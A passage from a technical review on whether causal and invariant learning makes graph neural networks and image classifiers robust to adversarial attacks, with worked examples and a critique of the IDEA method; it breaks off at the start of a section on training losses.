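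How hard a feature is to change matters as well as its place in the causal diagram. In an example from Miller and colleagues, *X* causes the label *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and the classifier uses only *Z*. If raising *X* and *Z* together is easier than raising *Z* alone, people raise both, which improves their true labels instead of only gaming the classifier. Defenders of graph models can likewise point out that real attackers have limited access. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* concludes that robustness is a central concern where adversaries are active and a more theoretical one elsewhere.

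### A vote among neighbours

Defenders can also answer that an attacker with a limited budget leaves most traces of the hidden cause in place, so a good model can still infer the cause. How much this helps depends on how the model combines the traces.

Suppose a graph has two equally common classes, and each of a node's five neighbours independently shares its label with probability 0.8 in every environment. A model predicts the majority class among the neighbours. It is right when three, four or all five share the node's label, which happens with probability 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421. The majority vote is an invariant feature because these probabilities are the same in every environment.

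Each node also has a spurious attribute, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time in one environment and 60% in another. An attacker who knows the labels can now add edges to nodes of the opposite class or flip the attribute:

| Attack on each node | Neighbour vote | Spurious attribute, first environment | Spurious attribute, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 95% | 60% |
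| Two edges to opposite-class nodes | 73.7% | 95% | 60% |
| Four edges to opposite-class nodes | 32.8% | 95% | 60% |
| Attribute flipped wherever it is right | 94.2% | 0% | 0% |

With two added edges, the node has seven neighbours, and the vote is right only if at least four of the original five share the node's label. With four added edges, all five must share it. Six added edges would always make the vote wrong. The spurious attribute does not depend on the edges, so in the first environment it is the better defence against any edge attack, but it fails completely if the attacker can change it. In this example, resistance depends on which parts of the input the attacker can change, and stability across the two environments does not predict it.

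The damage depends more on which edges are added than on how many. A graph of 1,000 such nodes has 2,500 edges, and in about 205 of the nodes the vote is right by only three to two. Two new edges to nodes of the opposite class are enough to flip each of these votes. Each such edge adds a wrong vote at both ends, so an attacker who links the vulnerable nodes to one another needs only about 205 new edges, or 8% of the original total, to reduce accuracy to 73.7%. Adding 205 edges between random pairs of nodes, with ties broken at random, would reduce accuracy only to about 92.9%.

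Real attacks follow a similar pattern. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves, for the kind of GNN it analyses, that effective attacks on the edges of a homophilous graph (one in which linked nodes tend to share a label) must reduce its homophily. The attacker therefore has to break the same regularity that makes the neighbour vote work, although some edits reduce homophily without harming the predictions. In graphs where linked nodes tend to differ, which edits are effective depends on degree. When both nodes have many neighbours, the attacker does better by linking similar ones. *GJDNet* (2026) likewise describes attacks as inverting connectivity patterns, which creates mismatches between a node's links and its attributes.

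### Environments and single inputs

Random and targeted edges have such different effects because invariance is a property of distributions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst permitted change to one input. Two measures of risk make the difference explicit. For a model *f* and a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$, the worst-case risk across environments is

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \ \mathbb{E}_e\big[L(f(X), Y)\big]$$

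while the adversarial risk, for an attacker who can alter each input *X* within a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(X)$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat{X} \in \mathcal{B}(X)} L(f(\hat{X}), Y)\Big]$$

In the first formula, the maximum is outside the average, so examples are drawn at random from the worst environment. In the second, the attacker looks at every example and chooses the worst change for it. For instance, an environment in which the spurious attribute always had the opposite value would reduce the attribute's accuracy from 95% to 5%, while an attacker who flips it only where it is right reduces its accuracy to zero.

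Invariance alone does not guarantee even a low worst-case risk across environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, contrasts the search for invariant relationships with distributionally robust optimisation, which directly minimises the worst loss over nearby distributions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that an adversarial test has a precisely defined set of permitted changes, so a model performs at least as well against every other change in the set as it does against the worst one. Robustness to distribution shift is defined more loosely and covers any change that preserves the meaning of the input.

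The best theoretical support for the idea that stability across environments implies resistance to attack comes from *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020). It starts from the known fact that a regression model using only the label's direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case risk over all interventions on variables other than the label. The paper extends this result to cases with hidden variables and to narrower classes of intervention. *Causality for Machine Learning* describes adversarial attacks as optimised interventions, so the theorem may seem to cover them.

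There are two obstacles to applying the theorem to attacks. First, in its causal model, changing a label's causes can change the label, whereas an attacker changes the recorded data after the label is settled. Second, the theorem allows interventions of any strength, but every attack in this literature has a limited budget. Christiansen and colleagues note that causal models are not always the best choice when interventions have limited strength.

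The regression example from the previous section shows both effects. The causal predictor uses only $X_1$, the cause of *Y*, while ordinary regression relies mostly on $X_2$, an effect of *Y*. In the first environment, if the noise is normally distributed and has variance 1 in $X_2$, the mean squared errors are:

| Change to the data | Causal predictor | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.9 |
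| Every $X_2$ raised by 3 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Each $X_2$ moved by 3, in the direction that hurts ordinary regression more | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Each recorded $X_1$ moved by 3, in the direction that hurts the given predictor more | 34.1 | 1.4 |

Ordinary regression still outperforms the causal predictor under a uniform shift of 3, and falls behind only if the shift exceeds about 3.3. An attacker who chooses the direction of the shift for each example can put the causal predictor ahead with a shift of only 3, which supports the defenders' view. But an attacker who can tamper with the record of $X_1$ does far more damage to the causal predictor, because it depends entirely on $X_1$. If $X_1$ had really changed, *Y* would have changed with it and the causal predictor's error would have stayed at 10.

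Christiansen and colleagues also show that when interventions push the inputs outside the range of the training data, generalisation requires strong assumptions about how the label depends on those inputs. Attacks on graphs often push inputs outside that range, as in the neighbour example, where no training node had seven or nine neighbours.

### Attacked graphs as environments

Defenders can respond by counting attacked graphs as environments too. If *E* is the number of edges that the attacker has added to each node, then for the neighbour vote

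$$P(Y = A \mid \text{majority } A, E = e) = 0.942, \ 0.737, \ 0.328 \quad \text{for } e = 0, 2, 4$$

The invariance condition requires these three probabilities to be equal, so the vote is no longer invariant. After four edges are added, class B is the more likely label when the majority is for class A. Only the list of environments has changed, which shows that a feature that is invariant across every natural environment can stop being invariant once the list includes attacks.

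The longer list can also cause training to select the wrong feature. Suppose a defender has data only from the first environment and adds a copy in which every node has two hostile edges. The spurious attribute is right 95% of the time in both versions, so it satisfies the invariance condition, while the vote does not. A perfect invariant learner would therefore choose the attribute. Its accuracy would fall to 60% in the second environment, and to zero against an attacker who could flip attributes. If the defender also had data from the second environment, they would find that neither feature satisfies the condition.

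The attacker can swap edges instead of adding them, so that a model can't identify attacked nodes by their seven or nine neighbours and discount those neighbours' votes. Replacing two same-class neighbours with two from the opposite class leaves the node with five neighbours and reduces the vote's accuracy to 32.8%, the same as adding four edges.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* places adversarial training in the same framework by treating an adversary's possible attacks as the set of interventions. It also states that if the training environments do not match the possible ones, the additional error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case. Adding attacks to the training environments therefore replaces the general claim about invariant features with a narrower claim about the attacks included. IDEA uses this approach and learns its own attack domains to make them varied.

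### Recovering the feature in training

The third premise faces all the difficulties of invariant learning described earlier, and message passing adds another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, study single nodes with the model

$$Y = \tilde{A}^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2 = \tilde{A}^m Y + n_2 + \epsilon^e$$

The label is the result of *k* rounds of message passing on an invariant attribute $X_1$, plus noise. The spurious attribute $X_2$ depends on the labels of nearby nodes and on a term $\epsilon^e$ that varies by environment. The edges, and so the matrix $\tilde{A}$, may vary too. Without a graph, the equations become $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon^e$. Wang and colleagues prove that in this case both IRMv1 and VREx, which penalises the variance of the loss across environments, can learn to use only $X_1$.

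On a graph, the model must also find the right number of rounds. Suppose it ignores $X_2$ but uses *s* rounds of message passing and multiplies the result by θ. The IRMv1 penalty vanishes only if, in every environment,

$$\theta = \frac{(\tilde{A}^k X_1) \cdot (\tilde{A}^s X_1)}{\|\tilde{A}^s X_1\|^2}$$

If *s* = *k*, this equals 1 everywhere. Otherwise it depends on each environment's edges, and no single θ works for all of them. The penalty can thus rule out a model that uses only the invariant attribute. Wang and colleagues also prove that some models that use the spurious attribute satisfy both objectives. A network with a fixed depth other than *k* cannot reach the correct solution.

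As a remedy, they propose CIA, a method that pulls together the representations of nodes that have the same class but come from different environments. Under their causal model, this provably recovers both the invariant attribute and the correct depth. A second version, CIA-LRA, needs no environment labels and compares nearby nodes instead. Across four datasets in which the distribution of inputs shifts, average accuracy was 57.7% for ordinary training, 57.6% for IRM, 58.5% for VREx, 59.7% for CIA and 61.9% for CIA-LRA. The third premise is therefore more plausible for some methods than for others, but the gains are modest, and the shifts were natural, with no attacker.

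A defender also cannot confirm that training has succeeded. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) observes that invariance across all environments is impossible to verify without further assumptions, because only the training environments are available. Recent tests support this. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compared graph methods under changes in node degree, time, molecular scaffold and the set of entities, and found that their ranking changed with the type of shift. Even under scaffold changes alone, GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, lost the least accuracy on one collection of molecules, while UniGraph2 lost the least on another.

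### Reading the feature from an attacked graph

A model that learned the correct causal subgraph in training still has to find it in each new graph, and an attacker can interfere with that step. The closest evidence comes from explainers, tools that pick out the subgraph most responsible for a GNN's prediction. Their task resembles the extraction step in DIR and CIGA, although those methods train the extractor together with the classifier.

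*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) formulates the attack as a search for an altered graph $\hat{G}$ that differs from the original *G* by fewer than *B* edge changes, but whose extracted subgraph $g(\hat{G})$ is very different from $g(G)$. Here *g* is the explainer and *B* is the perturbation budget. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) designs two such attacks on a widely used type of explainer. Both score edges by their importance to the explanation, then add or delete the most important ones. If such an attack succeeded against an invariant defence, the classifier would receive the wrong subgraph and would no longer be using the causal relation, even though that relation still held.

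*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) introduces XGNNCert, a defence that builds many subgraphs from the input graph and from its complete version, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. It then takes a majority vote over the predictions and another over the explanations. A small number of edge changes can alter only a limited number of votes, so when the winning margin is large enough, the prediction provably stays the same and the explanation stays close to the original under any attack that changes up to a stated number of edges.

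XGNNCert shows that the fourth premise can hold. But its guarantee comes from the voting scheme and the size of the margin, and would apply equally to a classifier that relied on spurious features. Tao and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for IDEA, since their formal result assumes that some function recovers the causal feature from the attacked graph.

### Attribute changes and the weights of the network

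For changes to node attributes, a 2026 result gives the worst case exactly, at least for a simplified network. Mafi and colleagues remove the non-linear steps from a GCN with *L* layers, so that its output is $\hat{A}^L X W$, where *W* is the product of the layers' weight matrices. Adding a change Δ*X* to the attributes then changes the output by $\hat{A}^L \Delta X W$. If the squares of all the changes may sum to at most γ, their separation principle states that

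$$\max_{\|\Delta X\|_F^2 \leq \gamma} \big\| \hat{A}^L \Delta X W \big\|_2^2 = \sigma_1(W)^2 \, \gamma$$

where $\sigma_1(W)$ is the leading singular value of *W*, the most by which the weights can stretch any direction in attribute space. The two parts of the network contribute separately. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ is 1, so message passing can at best hand on a change at full strength. It does so when the attacker spreads the change across nodes by the degree rule described earlier. The weights then amplify the change most if it points along their leading singular direction. The optimal attack combines these two choices and needs no search.

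The formula does not depend on whether the weights apply to causal or spurious features. A network with a weight of 1 on a causal attribute and 0 on a spurious one has $\sigma_1 = 1$, and so does a network with the two weights swapped. In the linear example behind EERM, if message passing follows the GCN's rule, the invariant model's correct weights (1 and 0) have $\sigma_1 = 1$, while the weights from ordinary training (2/3 and 1/3) have $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{5}/3 \approx 0.75$. An attacker with the same budget can therefore move the invariant model's output a third further than the ordinary model's.

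Defenders can fairly object that the size of the change in the output does not determine the number of errors. A prediction flips only if the change exceeds the margin between classes, and a model that relies on spurious features may have small margins, or wrong predictions, once the environment changes. But robustness then depends on the ratio between margin and sensitivity, which invariance does not control. For the same reason, Mafi and colleagues reject penalising large weights as a remedy. Halving all the weights halves the attacker's effect but also halves every margin, so the predictions flip as easily as before.

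The formula is not always an upper bound for the real network, which has non-linear steps, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is. Suppose the first layer turns *x* into the pair (*x*, −*x*) and the second adds the two together. Without the non-linear step, the output is always zero, so $\sigma_1(W) = 0$. If that step replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is the absolute value of *x*, which an attacker can change. The formula also does not cover changes to edges.

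In experiments on real GCNs, the attack nonetheless reduced accuracy on Cora from 82.7% to 16.0% at the largest budget. It transferred almost perfectly to four other architectures on graphs with continuous attributes, but only 21% to 69% of the damage carried over on graphs with binary attributes, where the networks' leading directions differed. In a gray-box test, invariant training could therefore weaken an attack computed on an ordinary GCN by changing the direction of the weights, even if the defended model were just as vulnerable to an attack computed on its own weights.

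The defences that follow from this analysis do not try to identify causal features. Mafi and colleagues penalise any movement of the output under the worst attribute change, which they recompute at each training step. On Cora, this raised accuracy under attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered accuracy on clean data by half a point. On PubMed, a larger citation network, it raised accuracy under attack only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the defence against adaptive attacks in other directions. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) proposes GCORN, a GCN built around orthonormal weights. The singular values of an orthonormal matrix all equal 1, so there is no direction the weights amplify more than others for an attacker to exploit. GCORN outperformed existing defences against attribute attacks in node and graph classification.

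## Evidence from images on adversarial training and spurious features

Researchers have tested the link between spurious features and attacks mostly on images, where an attacker slightly changes the pixels' colour values. In some experiments, they tested whether causal methods make a classifier harder to attack. In others, they tested whether adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on spurious features, and found that it can make the classifier rely on them more.

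### Defences that blame spurious features

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, argue that models are vulnerable because they focus on spurious correlations. Their causal diagram contains the structure

label ← content → image ← style

The image is a collider, so style and label are dependent given the image, although style does not affect the label. A network can use this dependence to classify ordinary images. An attacker then chooses changes that remove it.

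Their defence adds a second task to adversarial training. It defines style as the part of the network's internal representation that the main classifier ignores, and trains another classifier to predict the label from that part, on both clean and attacked images. Without this task, the simplest version of the method is standard adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The extra task raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 80.4%. Adding the task to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 54.6%. An adaptive attack that included the defence's own loss did almost no further damage.

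These gains are real but small, and they do not show that the model stopped using spurious features. The extra task trains the network to keep style predictive of the label under attack. The test images also came from the same datasets as the training images, so the natural correlations between style and label remained. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) criticises some earlier causal defences for merely paralleling existing variants of adversarial training.

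*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses instrumental variables, a tool from economics. An economist cannot estimate how education affects earnings just by comparing people with more and less education, because ability influences both education and earnings. Living near a college can serve as an instrument if it affects earnings only through education. In the paper, the instrument is the change that an attack causes in a network's internal features. One small network learns a version of this change that supports the correct prediction, while another produces worst-case changes to mislead it. Training then pulls the features of attacked images towards the resulting "causal features".

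Kim and colleagues added this step, CAFE, to five forms of adversarial training on three architectures and three datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose in all 45 combinations by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images fell in 32 of them.

The causal interpretation is less well supported than these results. The method selects features for predicting the label correctly under attack, so their success at this is expected. To support the claim that the instrument has no direct effect, Kim and colleagues passed the change alone through the rest of the network and obtained 0.0% accuracy. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the change does carry information about the label, by steering predictions away from the correct class.

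*Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also uses instrumental variables to separate robust from non-robust features, and reports better robustness on five image datasets.

### Invariant learning under attack

Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, ran a more direct test by training models for stability across environments and then attacking them, using five image datasets. Under a PGD attack, average accuracy was 1.4% for both ordinary training and VREx, the variance penalty described earlier, and 2.7% for CDANN, which reduces differences between environments. On the coloured digits, the dataset designed to show the benefits of invariant learning, ordinary training scored 5.8%, VREx 6.4% and CDANN 8.2%. The comparison did not include IRM.

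An attack this strong leaves little room for differences, so the result does not rule out some benefit against weaker attacks, but it does show that invariant training cannot replace a defence. The two algorithms that Zou and Liu designed to directly reduce adversarial risk averaged more than 53%.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain how the two kinds of training differ. For a small budget ε, adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus the first of these penalties. Their own method, DAT, applies one shared change to all images from an environment *e*, and so adds the second for each environment:

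$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon\, \big\|\mathbb{E}_e \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big\|$$

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each pixel. In the second formula, the parts of the gradient that differ from image to image cancel out, leaving the parts due to what the images of one environment have in common, such as a grassy background. IRMv1's penalty also depends on an average over each environment, and Xin and colleagues prove that this penalty is the square of a reweighted version of DAT's.

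| Test accuracy | Coloured digits | NICO (objects in changing contexts) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial training, one change per image | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| DAT, one change per environment | 68.4% | 72.6% |

The differences on NICO are within the margin of error, unlike those on the digits. Training against changes to individual images did not reduce the model's reliance on colour, while training against changes to whole environments removed much of it.

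Invariance methods do help against attacks when the training environments are different types of attack. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treated each type of attack as an environment and applied REx, the family of methods that includes VREx. On handwritten digits, accuracy against a set of attacks rose from 3.4% with the best earlier method to 25.9% with REx. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 16.9% to 23.5%.

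### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) starts from a linear model in which the label is a weighted sum of "core" features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about the label once the core features are known. Ordinary training with enough data gives the spurious features zero weight.

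The attacker may add a change δ to the features, subject to a limit on its size. There are three common ways to measure that size. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. Against a predictor with weights θ, the best attack increases every error by ε‖θ‖, measured in a matching norm:

- An ℓ₁ attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so the damage is ε times that weight.
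- An ℓ₂ attacker spreads the budget in proportion to the weights, so the damage is ε times their length.
- An ℓ∞ attacker changes every feature by the full ε, so the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

If the data are normally distributed and σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, the expected loss under attack is

$$\sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma\,\|\theta\| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

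Training against the attack therefore favours weights with a small norm, even at some cost in accuracy. Suppose there is one core feature with variance 1, the label equals it plus noise of variance 0.01, and a spurious feature, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.8 with it. One predictor gives the core feature a weight of 1. Another gives each feature a weight of 0.5. With ε = 1, the formula gives these losses:

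| Attack | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| ℓ₁ | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| ℓ₂ | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.17 | 1.64 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature on a scale three times as large | 1.17 | 0.91 |

Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, the second predictor does better because the attacker must split the budget between the features or leave one unchanged. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε, so adding the spurious one doesn't help. The last row is different because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight (here 1/6) to make the same contribution, so the same ε changes the output less.

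If the environment changed so that the two features were no longer correlated, the second predictor's error on clean data would rise from 0.11 to 0.51, while the first predictor's would stay at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it did so only when those features had a larger scale. Their analysis assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input and that the expected loss is known exactly, so it excludes errors from learning on a finite sample.

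### Tests on image classifiers

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ResNets, a standard type of image network. The 20 classifiers were ResNets of two sizes, trained against ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each attack type. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

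| Benchmark | What the test changes | Result for adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and similar damage to the whole image | Accuracy stayed in roughly constant proportion to accuracy on ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint of household objects | Accuracy fell by more than that proportion |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or on the background | Relative sensitivity to the object fell under both norms |
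| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or spurious regions | Relative sensitivity to core regions fell consistently only under ℓ₂ |
| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds from random classes instead of the same class | Larger loss than ordinary models for 9 of 10 ℓ₂ models and 5 of 10 ℓ∞ models |
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water and water birds over land | Larger loss for all 10 ℓ₂ models and 6 of 10 ℓ∞ models |

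Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could explain some of these losses. The larger ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.8% with ordinary training and 56.1% with the largest ℓ₂ budget. But if the models were just worse overall, they should have done worse on both ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. They did worse only on ObjectNet, where the link between object and setting was broken. On ImageNet-9, the same ℓ₂ model lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds were random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary model.

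The evidence is strong for ℓ₂ training but mixed for ℓ∞, where results on the last two benchmarks were split nearly evenly. In a larger architecture, some ℓ∞ models relied less on backgrounds than the ordinary model, which the linear theory does not explain.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a spurious feature could protect a model. They gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually matched the class group, trained ordinary networks on them, and kept the correlation intact at test time. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation, by up to four times as much as accuracy on clean images. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so an attacker held to that limit could not remove it.

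This contradicts the claim that spurious correlations in general cause vulnerability, but not the claim that some of them do. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their spurious features may differ from the subtle ones that earlier researchers blamed. Small changes can't easily erase a tint or a background, but they may easily reverse a faint texture. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on features the attacker can easily change, whether they are causal or spurious.

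By contrast, *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) proves that a model robust to small input changes generalises to distributions close to the training distribution. Both results can hold, because a new background changes an image far more than the small changes the theorem covers.

### Exceptions at small budgets

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, look for conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to compute an attack on every training example, and train a second classifier on the attacked data. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

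The outcome depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training and on each feature's separability, which is the distance between its two clusters of values relative to the noise. With a budget of 0.01, ℓ₂ attacks generally lowered the second classifier's accuracy on the test data. ℓ∞ attacks could raise its accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both kinds of attack lowered its accuracy.

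A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. The spurious feature has the same two clusters but matches the label only 60% of the time, so its average in the positive class is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack that moves both features by 0.01 towards the other class removes 0.5% of the core feature's signal and 2.5% of the spurious feature's, so the second classifier relies slightly more on the core feature. If the core clusters were instead at ±1, and the spurious clusters were at ±3 and matched the label 95% of the time, the core feature would lose more of its signal (1%) than the spurious one (0.4%). An ℓ₂ attack moves each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gave it, so the core feature loses the larger share of its signal.

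The study refines the earlier result more than it refutes it. Moayeri and colleagues had already found that ℓ∞ training increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had the larger scale. Wang and colleagues add that reliance can fall, which might explain the unexpected ℓ∞ results on images. But they tested only linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, because separability is hard to measure in real images. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at each step, gave the same pattern on those data. The budget of 0.01 is a hundredth of the standard deviation of the noise, so the effects should also be small.

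### From pixels to edges

Some of these arguments transfer to graphs more easily than others. The diagram behind CausalAdv needs no norm, but it requires the attack to leave the content unchanged. People can check this on images by looking, but no comparable check exists for most graphs. CAFE works with a network's internal features, which are continuous in a GNN too, but it also has to find a small input change that reproduces the causal features, and there may be no set of edge flips that does so. DAT adds the same change to every input in an environment. This makes sense for node attributes, which mean the same thing at every node, but two molecules have no common list of edges to change.

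For continuous node attributes, the linear argument of Moayeri and colleagues applies almost directly. In the earlier paper-classification example, the ℓ₂ effect allowed an attacker to move the invariant model's output further than the ordinary model's. Training against such an attack would favour the spurious attribute for the same reason.

The exact loss formula does not apply to edges, which are either present or absent. The attacker's need to divide a budget does apply. Each flip changes one entry by exactly 1, so a limit on the number of flips is an ℓ₁ limit with the added rule that no entry can change by more than 1. Suppose a linear score gives equal weights, adding up to 1, to a set of edges, and each flip removes one edge's contribution:

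| Flips allowed | Score lost with 5 core edges | Score lost with 5 core and 5 spurious edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The spurious edges offer protection when the attacker has a small budget, as in the ℓ₁ case, but not when the attacker can flip everything, as in the ℓ∞ case with equal scales. A real GNN is more complicated because an added edge also changes the weights of a node's other messages and affects nodes further away.

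The exceptions that Wang and colleagues found have no direct counterpart for edges. They depend on moving every feature by a small amount, but an edge is either present or absent, so an ℓ∞ limit below 1 would allow no edge changes and a limit of 1 would allow all of them. The exceptions could still matter for continuous attributes.

Neither Moayeri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested graph models, so the trade-off remains a prediction for edge changes. To test it directly, researchers could use molecules with a known spurious scaffold to train one GNN normally and another against edge changes, then compare the two on clean molecules in which the scaffold no longer predicts the label. If the budget argument is right, the second model should lose more accuracy if the training attacks could not disguise the scaffold with few edge changes, and less if the scaffold was the easiest part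 to change.

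## Attacks treated as environments: the IDEA method and its guarantee

IDEA, which Tao and colleagues posted in 2023 and revised in 2024, combines adversarial training with invariant learning for node classification. It attacks the graph during training, sorts the attacked examples into domains, and looks for features that predict the label the same way in every domain. The training goals follow reasonably well from a causal diagram, but there are more serious problems with the losses used in place of those goals and with the proof that the method works.

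### A causal model of two connected nodes

Connected nodes influence one another's data, but standard causal models treat examples as independent. Tao and colleagues therefore give each node its own copy of every variable and allow arrows between nodes. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025) builds a similar model to study fairness, and uses a double arrow for an effect that passes between individuals.

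For a node *i* with a neighbour *k*, the variables are:

- $C_i$, the hidden causal feature
- $Y_i$, the label
- $G_i$, the neighbourhood of *i* as the model receives it
- $T_i$, the perturbation
- $D_i$, the attack domain, a category of attack (such as its type or strength) that determines the perturbation

The causal feature $C_i$ has arrows to $Y_i$, $G_i$ and $G_k$. The attack domain $D_i$ has an arrow to $T_i$, which has arrows to $G_i$ and $G_k$. Node *k* has the same arrows with the indices swapped. In the credit-scoring example, an applicant's finances also appear in friends' records, and a fake friendship changes both people's records.

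Besides the path shown earlier, which runs through $G_i$, a second short path now connects the label to the attack domain through $G_k$:

$$Y_i \leftarrow C_i \rightarrow G_i \leftarrow T_i \leftarrow D_i \qquad\qquad Y_i \leftarrow C_i \rightarrow G_k \leftarrow T_i \leftarrow D_i$$

Conditioning on a collider, or on one of its effects, opens a path that the collider otherwise blocks, while conditioning on any other variable blocks the path. These rules give the five statements on which IDEA rests:

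| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| $C_i$ determines $Y_i$ | The only arrow into $Y_i$ comes from $C_i$ |
| $Y_i$ and $D_i$ are dependent given $G_i$ | Conditioning on the collider $G_i$ opens the left-hand path |
| $Y_i$ and $D_i$ are independent given $C_i$ | Every path from $Y_i$ passes through $C_i$, which is not a collider |
| $Y_i$ and $D_i$ are dependent given $G_k$ | Conditioning on the collider $G_k$ opens the right-hand path |
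| $Y_i$ and $D_i$ are independent given $C_k$ | Both colliders still block their paths |

For instance, ruling out an attack makes a record full of wealthy friends better evidence of sound finances.

In this diagram, the label and attack domain are independent without any conditioning, so their independence given the neighbour's causal feature $C_k$ does little to characterise $C_k$. They would also be independent given a constant. The independence given $C_k$ fails if applicants with poor finances are the ones who attack, which adds an arrow from $C_i$ to $D_i$. The label and attack domain are then still independent given $C_i$, but not given $C_k$, because $C_k$ does not block the new path $Y_i \leftarrow C_i \rightarrow D_i$.

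### Three training goals

IDEA trains an encoder Φ whose output $Z = \Phi(\hat{G})$ should behave like the causal feature and not like the raw neighbourhood. It has three goals:

- Predictive goal: maximise *I*(*Z*; *Y*), the information that a node's representation gives about its label.
- Node-based invariance goal: minimise *I*(*Y*; *D* | *Z*), so that the attack domain adds nothing about the label once the node's representation is known.
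- Structure-based invariance goal: minimise $I(Y; D \mid Z_{\mathcal{N}})$, where $Z_{\mathcal{N}}$ is the representation of a neighbour.

The predictive goal supplies the sufficiency condition, which rules out a constant output. Together the goals give

$$\max_{\Phi} \; I(Z; Y) - \big[ I(Y; D \mid Z) + I(Y; D \mid Z_{\mathcal{N}}) \big] \quad \text{with} \quad \hat{G}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} I(\Phi(\hat{G}); Y)$$

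The encoder works on $\hat{G}^*$, the permitted graph from which it can extract the least information about the labels.

This formula gives every term the same weight, which can make the price of a spurious feature too low. The two-laboratory example shows the problem if the laboratories play the part of attack domains. Molecules have no neighbouring examples, so only the first two terms apply (in bits):

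| Feature that the encoder keeps | Information about the label | Dependence on the laboratory, given the feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional group (invariant) | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Scaffold (spurious) | 0.390 | 0.014 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.489 | 0.012 | 0.476 |

The best encoder by this measure keeps both features. Keeping the functional group alone is better only if the invariance term has more than about 24 times the weight of the predictive term.

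### Losses that a network can minimise

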